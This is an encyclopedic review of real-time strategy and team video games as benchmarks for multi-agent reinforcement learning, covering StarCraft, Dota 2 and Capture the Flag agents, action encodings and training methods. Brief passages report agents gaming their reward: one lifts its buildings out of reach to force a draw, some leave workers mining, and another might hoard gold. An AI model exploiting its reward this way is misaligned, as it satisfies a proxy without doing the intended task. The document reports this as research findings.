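# Real-time strategy and team video games as benchmarks for multi-agent learning

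## From board games to real-time team games

Researchers have used real-time strategy games and team video games to test artificial intelligence since the early 2000s, especially in multi-agent learning, which studies programs that learn among other players, some of which are also learning. In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players gather resources, build and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, is the standard example. Dota 2, which Valve Corporation released in 2013, is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), in which two teams, usually of five, compete and each player controls one hero. Researchers have also used Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a shooting game in which each player sees through one character's eyes.

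Board games served as benchmarks before video games did. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021), the paper on OpenAI's Dota 2 system, lists backgammon (1992), chess (1997) and Go (2016) among the stepping stones in AI research. In all three, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and neither has a teammate.

### Three matches

A competitive StarCraft match usually sets one player against another. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units and buildings. Workers collect minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army of up to 200 units. Fog of war hides the parts of the map that are not near the player's own units and buildings, so players send out scouts. Players distinguish micromanagement (micro), the control of individual units in a fight, from macromanagement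 (macro), which covers the economy, production and overall strategy. A player wins by destroying the opponent's army and base. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) reports that a typical match lasts about 25 minutes and runs at 24 frames a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds. StarCraft II, the sequel, keeps this structure.

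In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and the match ends when a team destroys the enemy's ancient, typically after 45 minutes. Every player picks one hero from a pool of more than a hundred, each with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march in streams towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. Fog of war applies here too, but the five players on a team share everything their heroes see.

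Capture the Flag is a shorter game in which two teams, each with a base and a flag, try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag an opponent to knock them out for a while, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used a version in which a program generated a new map for every match, so no player could memorize the layout. Each player saw only a first-person view, in pixels, and had no channel outside the game for communicating with teammates.

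### What chess and Go leave out

A chess player can think for minutes without the position changing, but in an RTS game the opponent can keep acting during that time. Orders also take time to carry out, some have random effects, and each side commits to orders without knowing what the other is ordering at that moment. Fog of war also hides the opponent, and Dota 2 and Capture the Flag add teammates.

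These games are also very large. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five, built by Berner and colleagues, chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a match. Ontañón and colleagues estimated the size of StarCraft, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimated that of StarCraft II in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar.

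| Game | Decisions per game | Options at each decision | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 | Berner and colleagues |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 | Berner and colleagues |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | Berner and colleagues |
| StarCraft | about 36,000 frames | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | Ontañón and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10²⁶ | Vinyals and colleagues |

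These figures are not on the same scale. The StarCraft estimate assumes 50 to 200 units with about ten possible actions each, and it multiplies the options across units because a program can give every unit an order in the same frame. In Dota 2, each player directs only one hero. Many of the options are also nearly identical, such as walking to one of two adjacent spots, so the raw counts probably overstate how much harder the choice is. The number of decisions is a more reliable comparison, and Dota 2 has 250 times as many as chess.

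In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) wrote that they were drawn to these games because people could cope with their complexity while machines could not. They did not find complexity alone a convincing reason to study a game. They suspected that people manage by thinking in layers of abstraction ("hold the ramp", "expand now") and never consider most of the 10⁵⁰ options. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for choosing Dota 2, which seemed out of reach of the learning methods then available.

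### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a number, the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps what it has observed to probabilities over its actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

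where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The obvious reward for a match is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end. Over the 20,000 steps of a Dota 2 match, this gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the value of a final win at the start of the match is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths. A discount factor closer to 1 helps with that, but the agent still has only one number to judge 20,000 decisions by. Working out which action caused a reward is called the credit assignment problem. It is harder in a team game because five players share a win, and one of them may have contributed nothing to it.

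One common remedy is reward shaping, which gives agents small, frequent rewards for events that tend to lead to victory. Berner and colleagues rewarded their agents for actions such as collecting resources, and subtracted the opposing team's rewards. In the Capture the Flag experiments, a comparison agent trained only on the final result did not improve. With hand-tuned shaping it improved, but levelled off below strong human players. A drawback of shaping is that it builds in the designer's opinion of good play. If the reward for gold is too large, an agent may go on collecting gold when it could end the match.

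An agent also needs opponents. In self-play it trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has opponents at roughly its own level. But strategies can form a cycle, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Vinyals and colleagues warn that an agent may go around such a cycle indefinitely, learning to beat its latest self and forgetting how to beat an earlier one.

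The same circles cause trouble for measurement. Researchers usually report strength as an Elo rating, a score fitted from game results. In the usual form, a player rated R_A should score against a player rated R_B at a rate of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points predicts 76 per cent and a lead of 400 points 91 per cent. StarCraft II's matchmaking rating (MMR) works similarly. But consider the top three programs in a 2011 StarCraft competition, whose results Churchill, in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, records. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. No three ratings can reproduce that. If Skynet stands above UAlbertaBot and UAlbertaBot above Aiur, the formula has Skynet beating Aiur comfortably.

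### Remembering and guessing

A chess player can choose a move from the current position alone, but a player under fog of war needs more than what is currently visible. A small example can show how much is lost by relying on the current view. A StarCraft player faces an opponent who is equally likely to attack early with ground units or later with flying units. At minute five the player must build either ground or anti-aircraft defences, and wins only if they match the opponent's plan. At minute three a scout reaches the enemy base, sees whether it has two barracks, and dies. Suppose that opponents planning a ground attack have two barracks by then in 90 per cent of games, and those planning an air attack in 30 per cent.

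By minute five the fog has closed again and the screen looks the same either way. A policy that uses only the current screen therefore wins half its games. A policy with a memory can apply Bayes' rule. After a sighting of two barracks, the probability of a ground attack is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

and if the second barracks was missing, the probability of an air attack is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. Two barracks turn up in 60 per cent of games, so a player who always backs the likelier plan wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 80 per cent. Memory is worth 30 percentage points here. The last 20 are a matter of guessing, unless the player pays for another scout.

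The opponent can also change the 30 per cent. An air player who knows how this defender reasons can build a second barracks as a bluff in 90 per cent of games. If the bluff has no downside, seeing the barracks no longer helps the defender, who goes back to winning half the time. So the right inference depends on the opponent's policy, which keeps changing during training.

### The formal model

The general model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game. Following the definition in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it consists of

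- N agents (ten in Dota 2);
- a set S of states, where a state is the complete situation, including whatever the fog conceals;
- for each agent i, a set Aⁱ of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where a = (a¹, …, aᴺ) is the joint action, one choice per agent, all made at once;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rⁱ(s, a);
- for each agent i, a set Oⁱ of possible observations, and a function O for the probability of each observation;
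- a discount factor γ.

Agent i sees only its own observations, not the state s, and remembers its own actions, so its policy has the form πⁱ(aⁱₜ | hⁱₜ), where the history hⁱₜ = (oⁱ₀, aⁱ₀, oⁱ₁, …, oⁱₜ) contains its observations up to step t and its earlier actions. The notation follows *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Because the policy depends on this history, the networks in these games nearly always have some form of memory. Each agent aims to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ) ], which depends on every agent's policy.

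If all the reward functions are equal, R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classes this as an identity of definition, meaning that a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff and a Dec-POMDP are the same tuple under two names. A StarCraft duel is the opposite case, with R¹ = −R². Dota 2 combines the two, since the five players on one team share a result and the five on the other team get its opposite.

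Researchers often simplify the problem by treating some of the players as part of the environment. If they freeze the opposing Dota 2 team's policies, the remaining five players face a Dec-POMDP. If they also freeze the policies of four teammates, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán points out that this last step is exact only while the other players' policies stay fixed. Once the others are learning too, the agent's environment changes, and the guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold.

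Even with one shared reward and complete knowledge of the rules, planning for a team is very hard in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that deciding whether a team of two or more can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The corresponding problem for a single agent with partial observations is complete for PSPACE, which most theorists believe is an easier class.

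Their proof illustrates why it is hard to plan for teammates who cannot see what the others see. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's, and the team receives a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. To be certain of avoiding the penalty, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, because the environment could pick any two squares.

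The theorem is about solving the worst instances exactly, so it does not rule out a trained network playing a particular game very well. Some games also expose a team to this difficulty more than others. Dota 2 heroes share their vision, and Berner and colleagues describe the five observations as nearly identical, which makes it easier for each hero to predict what the others will do. In Capture the Flag, each player has only its own view.

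### Hand-written bots, 2003 to 2017

Michael Buro of the University of Alberta called for work on these games in *Real-Time Strategy Games* (2003), which presented them as a new research challenge. A fuller version of the argument, *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, rated the computer opponents in commercial RTS games as poor by human standards. World-class programs existed mostly for slow, turn-based games with no hidden information. Ontañón and colleagues list the six problems this early work identified: resource management, decisions under uncertainty, spatial and temporal reasoning, collaboration between several AIs, opponent modelling, and planning against an adversary in real time.

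Commercial games seldom came with an interface for programs, so Buro's group wrote a free RTS game, ORTS, and ran contests on it from 2006 to 2009. Programmers then reverse-engineered StarCraft to create the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI, named after the game's expansion, Brood War), which appeared in 2009. BWAPI reads and writes the memory of the running game so that a C++ program can play in place of a person. Interest moved to StarCraft almost at once. The first annual competition took place in 2010 at AIIDE, a conference on AI in digital entertainment, where the organiser started games by hand on two laptops. Two more annual contests followed in 2011. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues (2018) report in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that by 2017 the AIIDE event alone had 28 entrants and 41,580 games.

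The entrants, or bots, were mostly collections of hand-written rules, with separate modules for strategy, building, scouting and combat. Some had one sophisticated component. Overmind, which won in 2010, steered flocks of flying units called mutalisks using potential fields, which pull units toward targets and push them away from dangers. UAlbertaBot searched for efficient build orders, the sequences in which a player constructs buildings. But a simple strategy could beat these bots. Overmind's developers did not enter it in 2011 because they had found that any early rush defeated it. In 2015 a newcomer, ZZZKBot, won one of the contests using only the fastest attack the game permits. It won two of the three contests in 2017 with four simple rushes.

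The bots did little learning, and it consisted largely of choosing among prepared strategies. From 2012 the AIIDE organisers let bots save information between games, and several used it to track which strategies worked against which opponent. This did not always improve a bot's final placing. UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60 to 68.6 per cent over the 2012 event as it learned that one of its three strategies was better than the others. Churchill, its co-author, calculated that it would have finished second instead of third had it used that strategy in every game. Learning mattered more by 2017, when Iron, which did not learn, led for most of the AIIDE contest until two bots that did learn overtook it around round 85 of 110.

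Ontañón and colleagues regarded pathfinding as mostly solved by 2013 and saw good solutions for small-scale micro, but they listed many more problems as open. No bot could watch an opponent and devise its own counter-strategy, or improve in any general way from experience. As evidence of the lack of adaptation, they cited replays from 2011 and 2012 in which the three best bots hardly varied their openings from one opponent to the next. Planning methods that worked in small fights did not scale to a whole match, especially with hidden information, and nobody had a good way to connect high-level decisions with low-level ones.

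Strong human players exploited this. In 2011 Oriol Vinyals, a former tournament player who was out of practice and who would later lead the AlphaStar work, beat Skynet, the AIIDE winner, 2–0. In the first game Skynet's opening rush nearly beat him, but the bot then sent its soldiers in one at a time, and when he switched to mutalisks it had too few defences against flying units. In the second game Skynet's army shot at medics while tanks destroyed it. Vinyals said the bot had "good macro, generally good micro, but bad strategic decisions", and criticised its lack of scouting. A year later Mike Lange, who played as Bakuryu and ranked among the best players outside Korea, ran a handful of small, fast units around inside Skynet's base. The bot's soldiers and half its workers chased them in vain while he built up his economy, and he won both games.

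Two-game matches are weak evidence, but rankings on the public ladder iCCup are consistent with their results. The ladder's ranks ran from E at the bottom through D, C, B and A to Olympic. The best bots ranked between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals mostly between A− and A+. BWAPI set no limit on how many orders the bots could give, so their low ranks were not due to slow input.

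By 2017, bots had somewhat closed the gap with weaker human players. At an event at Sejong University in Seoul, a novice lost to two of three bots and beat the third only because of a programming bug, and a middling player lost to all three. The professional Song Byung-gu won every game he played. BBC News, in *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*, reported his score as 4–0 and listed a Facebook entry among the bots he beat.

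Each of these contests was between one program and one opponent. Researchers had listed collaboration as a problem from the beginning, but in 2013 Ontañón and colleagues still described it as untouched.

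## How discrete and continuous actions are represented

The hand-written bots gave orders by calling BWAPI functions with arguments such as a unit and a pair of coordinates. A neural network outputs numbers, and its designers have to decide how to turn them into an order. This is awkward because an order in these games combines discrete and nearly continuous choices, and many standard reinforcement learning methods handle only one kind. The command and the units that carry it out are discrete because they are chosen from lists. The location and timing are nearly continuous, since shifting a target slightly usually changes little.

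### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presented a research version of the game that DeepMind had built with Blizzard. Researchers often call it PySC2, after its Python library. Unlike BWAPI, which bypassed the human interface, PySC2 imitates it. The agent receives feature layers, small grids that each record one property of every visible location, such as terrain height, unit type, owner or hit points. One set of layers covers the screen, the part of the map under the camera, and a coarser set covers the whole map. The agent also receives the numbers a human player would see, such as its minerals and gas. When Vinyals and colleagues tried playing from the feature layers, they found that 64 by 64 cells were enough to select and control small units.

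In PySC2, an action consists of a function and its arguments. There are about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. To move the selected units, a person presses M, holds shift to queue the order after earlier ones, and clicks on a destination. PySC2 combines these steps into one action, `move_screen(queued, screen)`. Selecting units by dragging a box is a separate action, `select_rect`, which takes two corners and a yes-or-no argument for whether to add to the current selection. The first agents acted once every eight frames and could not choose when to act. The release also included a raw interface, which lists the visible units and accepts orders for any of them by identifier. Later programs written by language models use this interface.

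### Counting the outputs for one order

On a screen of 84 by 84 cells, a move order can target any of 7,056 cells and can be queued or not, which makes 14,112 different orders. A network that treats each order as a separate option needs 14,112 outputs. One that chooses in turn whether to queue, then the column, then the row needs 2 + 84 + 84 = 170. Dragging a box takes two corners and a yes-or-no argument, which makes 2 × 7,056², or about 100 million, different actions. This agrees with the estimate by Vinyals and colleagues of roughly 10⁸ possible actions for the interface. Choosing the argument and each coordinate in turn needs only 2 + 4 × 84 = 338 outputs.

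Choosing in turn relies on the chain rule of probability. Write a⁰ for the function, a¹ to aᴸ for its arguments and h for what the agent has observed. The policy is then

π(a | h) = π(a⁰ | h) × π(a¹ | a⁰, h) × … × π(aᴸ | a⁰, …, aᴸ⁻¹, h).

A policy in this form is autoregressive, meaning that each choice depends on the ones before it. Language models produce text the same way, one token at a time. Suppose the agent picks "move" with probability 0.6, then "not queued" with 0.9, column 20 with 0.5 and row 35 with 0.4. The probability of the whole order is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.108. The formula is exact, so it can express any distribution over the 14,112 orders. The network saves computation by calculating probabilities only for the branch it has taken.

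An alternative that takes less computation is to choose all the parts independently, as the first PySC2 agents did. This can produce bad orders when there are two good ones to choose between. Suppose an agent should attack the top left of the screen half the time and retreat to the bottom right the other half. If it picks the command, the column and the row independently, all eight combinations are equally likely, but only two make sense. Three-quarters of its orders are mistakes, such as attacking a spot in its own base. An independent policy can still express any single fixed order, so this weakness matters less once an agent has settled on one. It matters more when the agent is exploring, imitating people who do different things, or trying to be unpredictable.

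Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 human replays to predict the players' actions, either choosing each part of an action independently or conditioning it on earlier choices. With independent choices, a network's top prediction for a screen location was right 9.5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on the function and earlier arguments modestly raised this to 10.5 per cent and top-five accuracy from 18.5 to 22.1 per cent. Accuracy on the minimap barely changed. An older network design, which discarded the layout of the screen and then predicted column and row separately, was right only 1.2 per cent of the time, so preserving the layout probably mattered more than conditioning on earlier choices.

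### Ruling out illegal actions

Most functions are unavailable at any moment. For example, a player cannot train a marine without selecting a barracks. PySC2 therefore gives the agent a list of the available functions, much as the game shows a human player which buttons work. The agent sets the probability of every other function to zero and rescales the rest, which is called masking. If only three functions are available and the network gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, they become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With masking, the agent does not have to learn by trial and error which functions are available.

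OpenAI Five similarly uses hand-written filters, which check, for instance, whether a spell is ready and has a valid target nearby. The network supports up to 30 main actions, but in the matches against the world champions, OG, an average of 8.1 were available at a time. The filters do not catch every invalid order, and an order with an invalid target has no effect. Berner and colleagues also used masking in training. An attack order does not use the network's choice of map location, so they left that choice out of the update, where it would have added noise.

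### How the first agents did

PySC2 came with seven mini-games, each testing one part of StarCraft II on a small map. Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs on them with A3C, a method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the network predicted. They trained each design 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps per run. The table gives average scores, and those for the trained agents come from the best run of the best design. The novice was a DeepMind game tester, and the expert was ranked Grandmaster, the top league.

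| Mini-game | Random actions | Best trained agent | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards with two marines | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and defeat zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat zerglings and banelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
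| Build marines | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents matched or beat the novice at simple movement and in two of the three combat games, but they did very badly at building marines, which requires gathering resources, building supply depots and barracks, and only then training marines. In that game, generating many random networks and keeping the best one, without any training, scored 8, slightly more than the trained agents. Just a year later, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported that an agent with a network module for comparing the things on the screen had achieved the best results to that point on six of the seven mini-games and outscored the Grandmaster on four.

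No agent won a full game against the easiest built-in AI. When the reward was the final result, the most successful agent learned to avoid losing by lifting its Terran buildings, which can fly, out of reach until the game ended in a draw at the 30-minute limit. Vinyals and colleagues also tried rewarding increases in the game's running score, which counts resources, units and buildings, but most of those agents left their workers mining and built nothing. Imitation worked better. The network trained on replays built more marines in full games than the reinforcement learning agents did in the mini-game, even though the mini-game had a restricted set of actions.

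### AlphaStar's sequence of choices

AlphaStar uses the raw interface, with restrictions that imitate a camera. It chooses an action type, such as "move" or "build", then how long to wait before observing the game again, whether to queue the order, which units should carry it out, and a target. The target is either a unit or a point on a 256 by 256 grid. The wait averages about 370 milliseconds, and a separate mechanism limits how often AlphaStar can act.

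Choosing the units is the hardest part of an action to encode. A PySC2 agent selects units by dragging a box, then gives the order as a separate action. AlphaStar can select any subset of its units in the same action as the order, and 20 units have more than a million subsets. A few hundred action types and 65,536 target points give only about 10⁷ combinations, so most of the 10²⁶ options that Vinyals and colleagues estimate for AlphaStar must come from the choice of units.

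An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of options, but the number of units changes throughout a match. AlphaStar therefore selects units with a pointer network, whose options are the items in its input. The network computes a vector for each unit, compares it with a query vector that represents the kind of unit to select, and turns the scores into probabilities. After selecting a unit, it updates the query and selects again, until it selects the option to stop. With 20 units, it makes at most 21 selections, each from at most 21 options.

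The size of this action space made training harder. AlphaStar learns partly from games played by slightly older versions of its network, and the usual correction for this compares how likely the old and new versions are to take the same action. Two versions rarely produce identical orders, so the correction discards useful experience, even when the only difference is a click one cell away that changes nothing in the game. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining arguments as independent in the correction. They also omitted the correction when training the network to estimate who would win.

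### Main actions in Dota 2 and gamepad actions in Quake

An OpenAI Five hero chooses a main action (move, attack, a spell, an item) and up to three parameters: a delay of 0 to 3 frames, one of 189 units, and a position on a 9 by 9 grid centred on the hero or on a chosen unit. Moving requires only a delay and a position, while attacking requires only a delay and a unit. The grid is coarse and covers only the hero's surroundings, but the hero can correct its course because it makes a new decision seven or eight times a second.

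Berner and colleagues found that a single set of outputs for choosing target units did not suit every action. It learned to aim spells in fights very well, but they expected these frequent choices to interfere with what the agent could learn about teleporting, which is rare and moves a hero across the map, so they gave teleporting its own outputs. They also added actions gradually, because an agent could quickly learn never to use a new one and so never discover when it helped. Scripts still handled buying items, improving abilities, arranging the inventory and steering the courier that delivers items. The team also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, so OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, did not have to select which units to command.

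In Capture the Flag, the agent's actions imitate a gamepad. The agent can turn left or right at two speeds or not turn; look up, down or neither; move left, right or neither; move forwards, backwards or neither; jump or not; and tag or not. Turning and looking are continuous in the game, but Jaderberg and colleagues allowed only these values, which leaves 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 combinations.

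| Action | Combinations | Outputs if each part is separate |
|---|---|---|
| PySC2, one move order (84 by 84 screen) | 14,112 | 170 |
| PySC2, dragging a box (84 by 84 screen) | about 100 million | 338 |
| OpenAI Five | 1,837,080 | 304, before the extra outputs for special cases |
| Capture the Flag | 540 | 18 |
| AlphaStar | about 10²⁶ | varies with the number of units |

### Keeping the numbers continuous

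Hausknecht and Stone (2015) avoided the grid in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, which uses Half Field Offense, a simplified version of simulated robot soccer. A player's dash and kick commands each take a power and a direction, while turn and tackle each take only a direction. The network outputs ten numbers, a score for each of the four commands and a value for each of the six continuous parameters, and the player carries out the command with the highest score.

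They trained it with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a method for continuous actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of an action. It also gives the direction in which changing each number would raise that estimate, and training nudges the first network that way. At first the critic kept pushing the numbers past their limits, asking for a dash at power 120 when the maximum is 100. Hausknecht and Stone's solution was to multiply each upward push on a parameter p by

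(p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min),

and each downward push by (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min). At power 90 an upward push counts for a tenth of its size, and above 100 it reverses. Two agents trained this way learned to score, while four agents trained with simpler ways of enforcing the limits did not.

Hausknecht and Stone trained seven agents with the successful method. All seven learned to score, and three did so more reliably than the hand-written program that won the 2012 RoboCup simulation title. Those three scored on 98 to 100 of their 100 attempts, compared with the champion's rate of 96.2 per cent, a thin margin given so few attempts. They took about 105 to 119 steps per goal, compared with 72 for the champion, but had no strong incentive to hurry. The goal was also empty, and each agent played without teammates.

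The critic in this method treats the command scores as if they were continuous quantities too. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning*, kept the command discrete. In their method, P-DQN, one network proposes the best parameters xₖ(s) for every command k in situation s. A second network estimates the value Q(s, k, xₖ) of each command with its proposed parameters, and the agent takes the command with the highest value. Training moves this estimate towards

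y = r + γ maxₖ Q(s′, k, xₖ(s′)),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best option in the next situation s′. Meanwhile it adjusts the first network to raise the sum of Q(s, k, xₖ(s)) over all commands.

On the same soccer task, nine P-DQN agents scored on 97.9 to 99.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts and took about 78 to 88 steps. Training took about an hour on two processors, whereas Hausknecht and Stone needed three days on a graphics card. But P-DQN ran 24 copies of the game in parallel, so the way it represents actions doesn't explain all of the time saved.

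Xiong and colleagues also tested P-DQN in a one-against-one mode of Honor of Kings, a mobile MOBA that they call King of Glory. The hero played against the built-in AI and had six commands, four of which took a direction or a position. P-DQN learned much faster than DDPG and eventually won easily. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) used a similar encoding for the same mode, with seven commands, four of them aimed in a continuous direction. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Discrete-Continuous Hybrid Action Spaces* (2019) later built a multi-agent method on P-DQN for team settings.

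*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) describes policies that sample a discrete action and then its continuous parameters, which is the autoregressive scheme with a continuous last step. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) returns to dividing parameters into regions, but learns different divisions for different situations and makes them finer where necessary. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) redefines the action as the settings of a probability distribution, such as the chance of each command. Those settings are continuous even when the commands are not, so the same method works for every kind of action.

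Other methods compress the action space. In HyAR, a 2022 method described in *Breaking the Grid* (2026), the agent outputs a short vector, and a decoder converts part of it into the nearest command and the rest into that command's parameters. *CHDP* (2026) treats a single player's action as a cooperative game between two agents, where one picks the command and the other picks parameters to suit it. Its success rate on hybrid-action benchmarks was up to 19.3 per cent higher than the best earlier method's.

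### What a grid loses

In a small experiment by Xiong and colleagues, discretising the actions led to worse results. An agent had to pull a sliding object into a circle of radius 0.1 and stop it there. P-DQN could pull in any direction. A standard method limited to eight directions learned quickly but settled on a worse solution, and its results varied more. It did worse because the nearest of eight directions can be 22.5 degrees off, and an object that starts one unit away and follows that line misses the centre by 0.38, almost four times the circle's radius. The agent can correct the path, but only with more imprecise pulls. A finer grid helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly when an action has several parameters. A plain list of cells also omits the information that neighbouring cells are nearly the same choice.

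Coarse control may have affected the Capture the Flag agents too. Only 0.5 per cent of their successful tags were at long range, compared with 17 per cent for human players. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the humans' finer control and sharper view of the game may explain this. Overall, though, the agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their tag attempts, compared with 48 per cent for humans, and won more games.

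The large systems could tolerate these losses because frequent decisions let an agent correct small errors, and StarCraft seldom requires more precision than a 256 by 256 grid offers. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar aims less precisely than people within the camera view, though more precisely outside it. A grid also makes it easier to learn from human replays. If half the players in some position attack on the left and half on the right, a network that chooses among grid cells can give each place a probability of one half, whereas a network trained to output the average click would send the army to the middle. P-DQN was tested with only one learning player and no teammates, so its results do not show whether continuous parameters would have improved the large systems.

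## Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena: teams that learn from pixels

Jaderberg and colleagues trained their Capture the Flag agents in teams of two from the start. They called their agent For The Win (FTW). DeepMind published the work as a preprint in 2018 and in *Science* in 2019.

A team can score a capture only while its own flag is at its base, so attack depends on defence. A tagged player returns to their base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier also drops the flag, which the owners can then return or the attackers can pick up again.

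The agents played in flat indoor mazes and on hilly outdoor landscapes with rocks and cacti. Fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times a match, each agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and any points it had just earned, then chose an action. It had no map, no list of the other players' positions and no human games to imitate. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience, so nothing controlled the team as a whole.

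Jaderberg and colleagues wanted agents that could play alongside anyone, even unfamiliar teammates with whom they had not agreed on a plan in advance. This is called ad hoc teamwork. An agent that always trains with the same partner may come to depend on that partner's habits, so the researchers drew the players for each training match from a population of agents.

### Evolving the rewards

Agents rewarded only for the final result had learned nothing, so they also needed rewards during the match. The game registers 13 kinds of event. Its standard scoring gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, and 1 for tagging anyone else or for picking up or returning a flag. It subtracts no points when the opponents score. FTW replaces these values with a table of 13 weights, w, which differs between agents and changes during training.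 If ρₜ is the event at step t, the agent's reward is rₜ = w(ρₜ).

Training then works on two levels. The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy of agent p to maximise its internal reward,

J_inner = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w_p(ρₜ) ].

The outer level adjusts the weights w_p and the settings of the learning process, or hyperparameters, φ_p, to maximise

J_outer = P(agent p's team wins).

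Both are averages over random maps, teammates and opponents. The outer level affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, by changing what the agent receives rewards for and how it learns. The inner level uses these to train a policy.

Both levels are necessary because the inner level discounts future rewards steeply. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 15 steps a second, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about 1 per cent of its value, so a win several minutes away has practically no influence on the inner level. Only the outer level connects the agent's play to the result of the match.

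The outer level uses population-based training (PBT), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once. Periodically, the training program picks two agents and estimates how often two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. If the first is too weak, it copies the second's network, reward weights and hyperparameters. Each copied reward weight and hyperparameter then has a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, so a reward weight of 1 might become 0.8 or 1.2. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change this way again. Over many rounds, the rewards and settings that produce winning agents spread through the population.

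The preprint gives the threshold for copying as a win probability of 70 per cent. Read literally, this would make the weaker of any two agents copy the stronger. IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software agents to work together* treats the threshold as a ratio, so that an agent copies only when its chances are less than 70 per cent of the other's. On either reading, copying makes the agents more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the method's limitations. They also call it greedy, because it favours settings that win now over those that might do better later.

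At the outer level of training, the only signal was whether the agents' team won the match. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account of the *Science* version, describes this as the single signal the agents learned from. But the researchers also chose the sign of every initial weight, positive for events such as returning a flag and negative for events such as an opponent's capture. Raising or lowering a weight by 20 per cent never reverses its sign, so evolution could change how much each event mattered but not whether it counted as good or bad.

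### Matching players by skill

To rate individual agents from team results, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's Elo rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If one agent is rated 100 points above another, a team of two copies of it is rated 200 points above a team of two copies of the other and should win 76 per cent of the time. This assumption cannot account for two players who are better together than their separate ratings suggest, which is a large part of what people mean by teamwork.

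For each training match, the program picks one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength. If the first agent would beat another with probability P, the other's relative chance of selection is

exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6.

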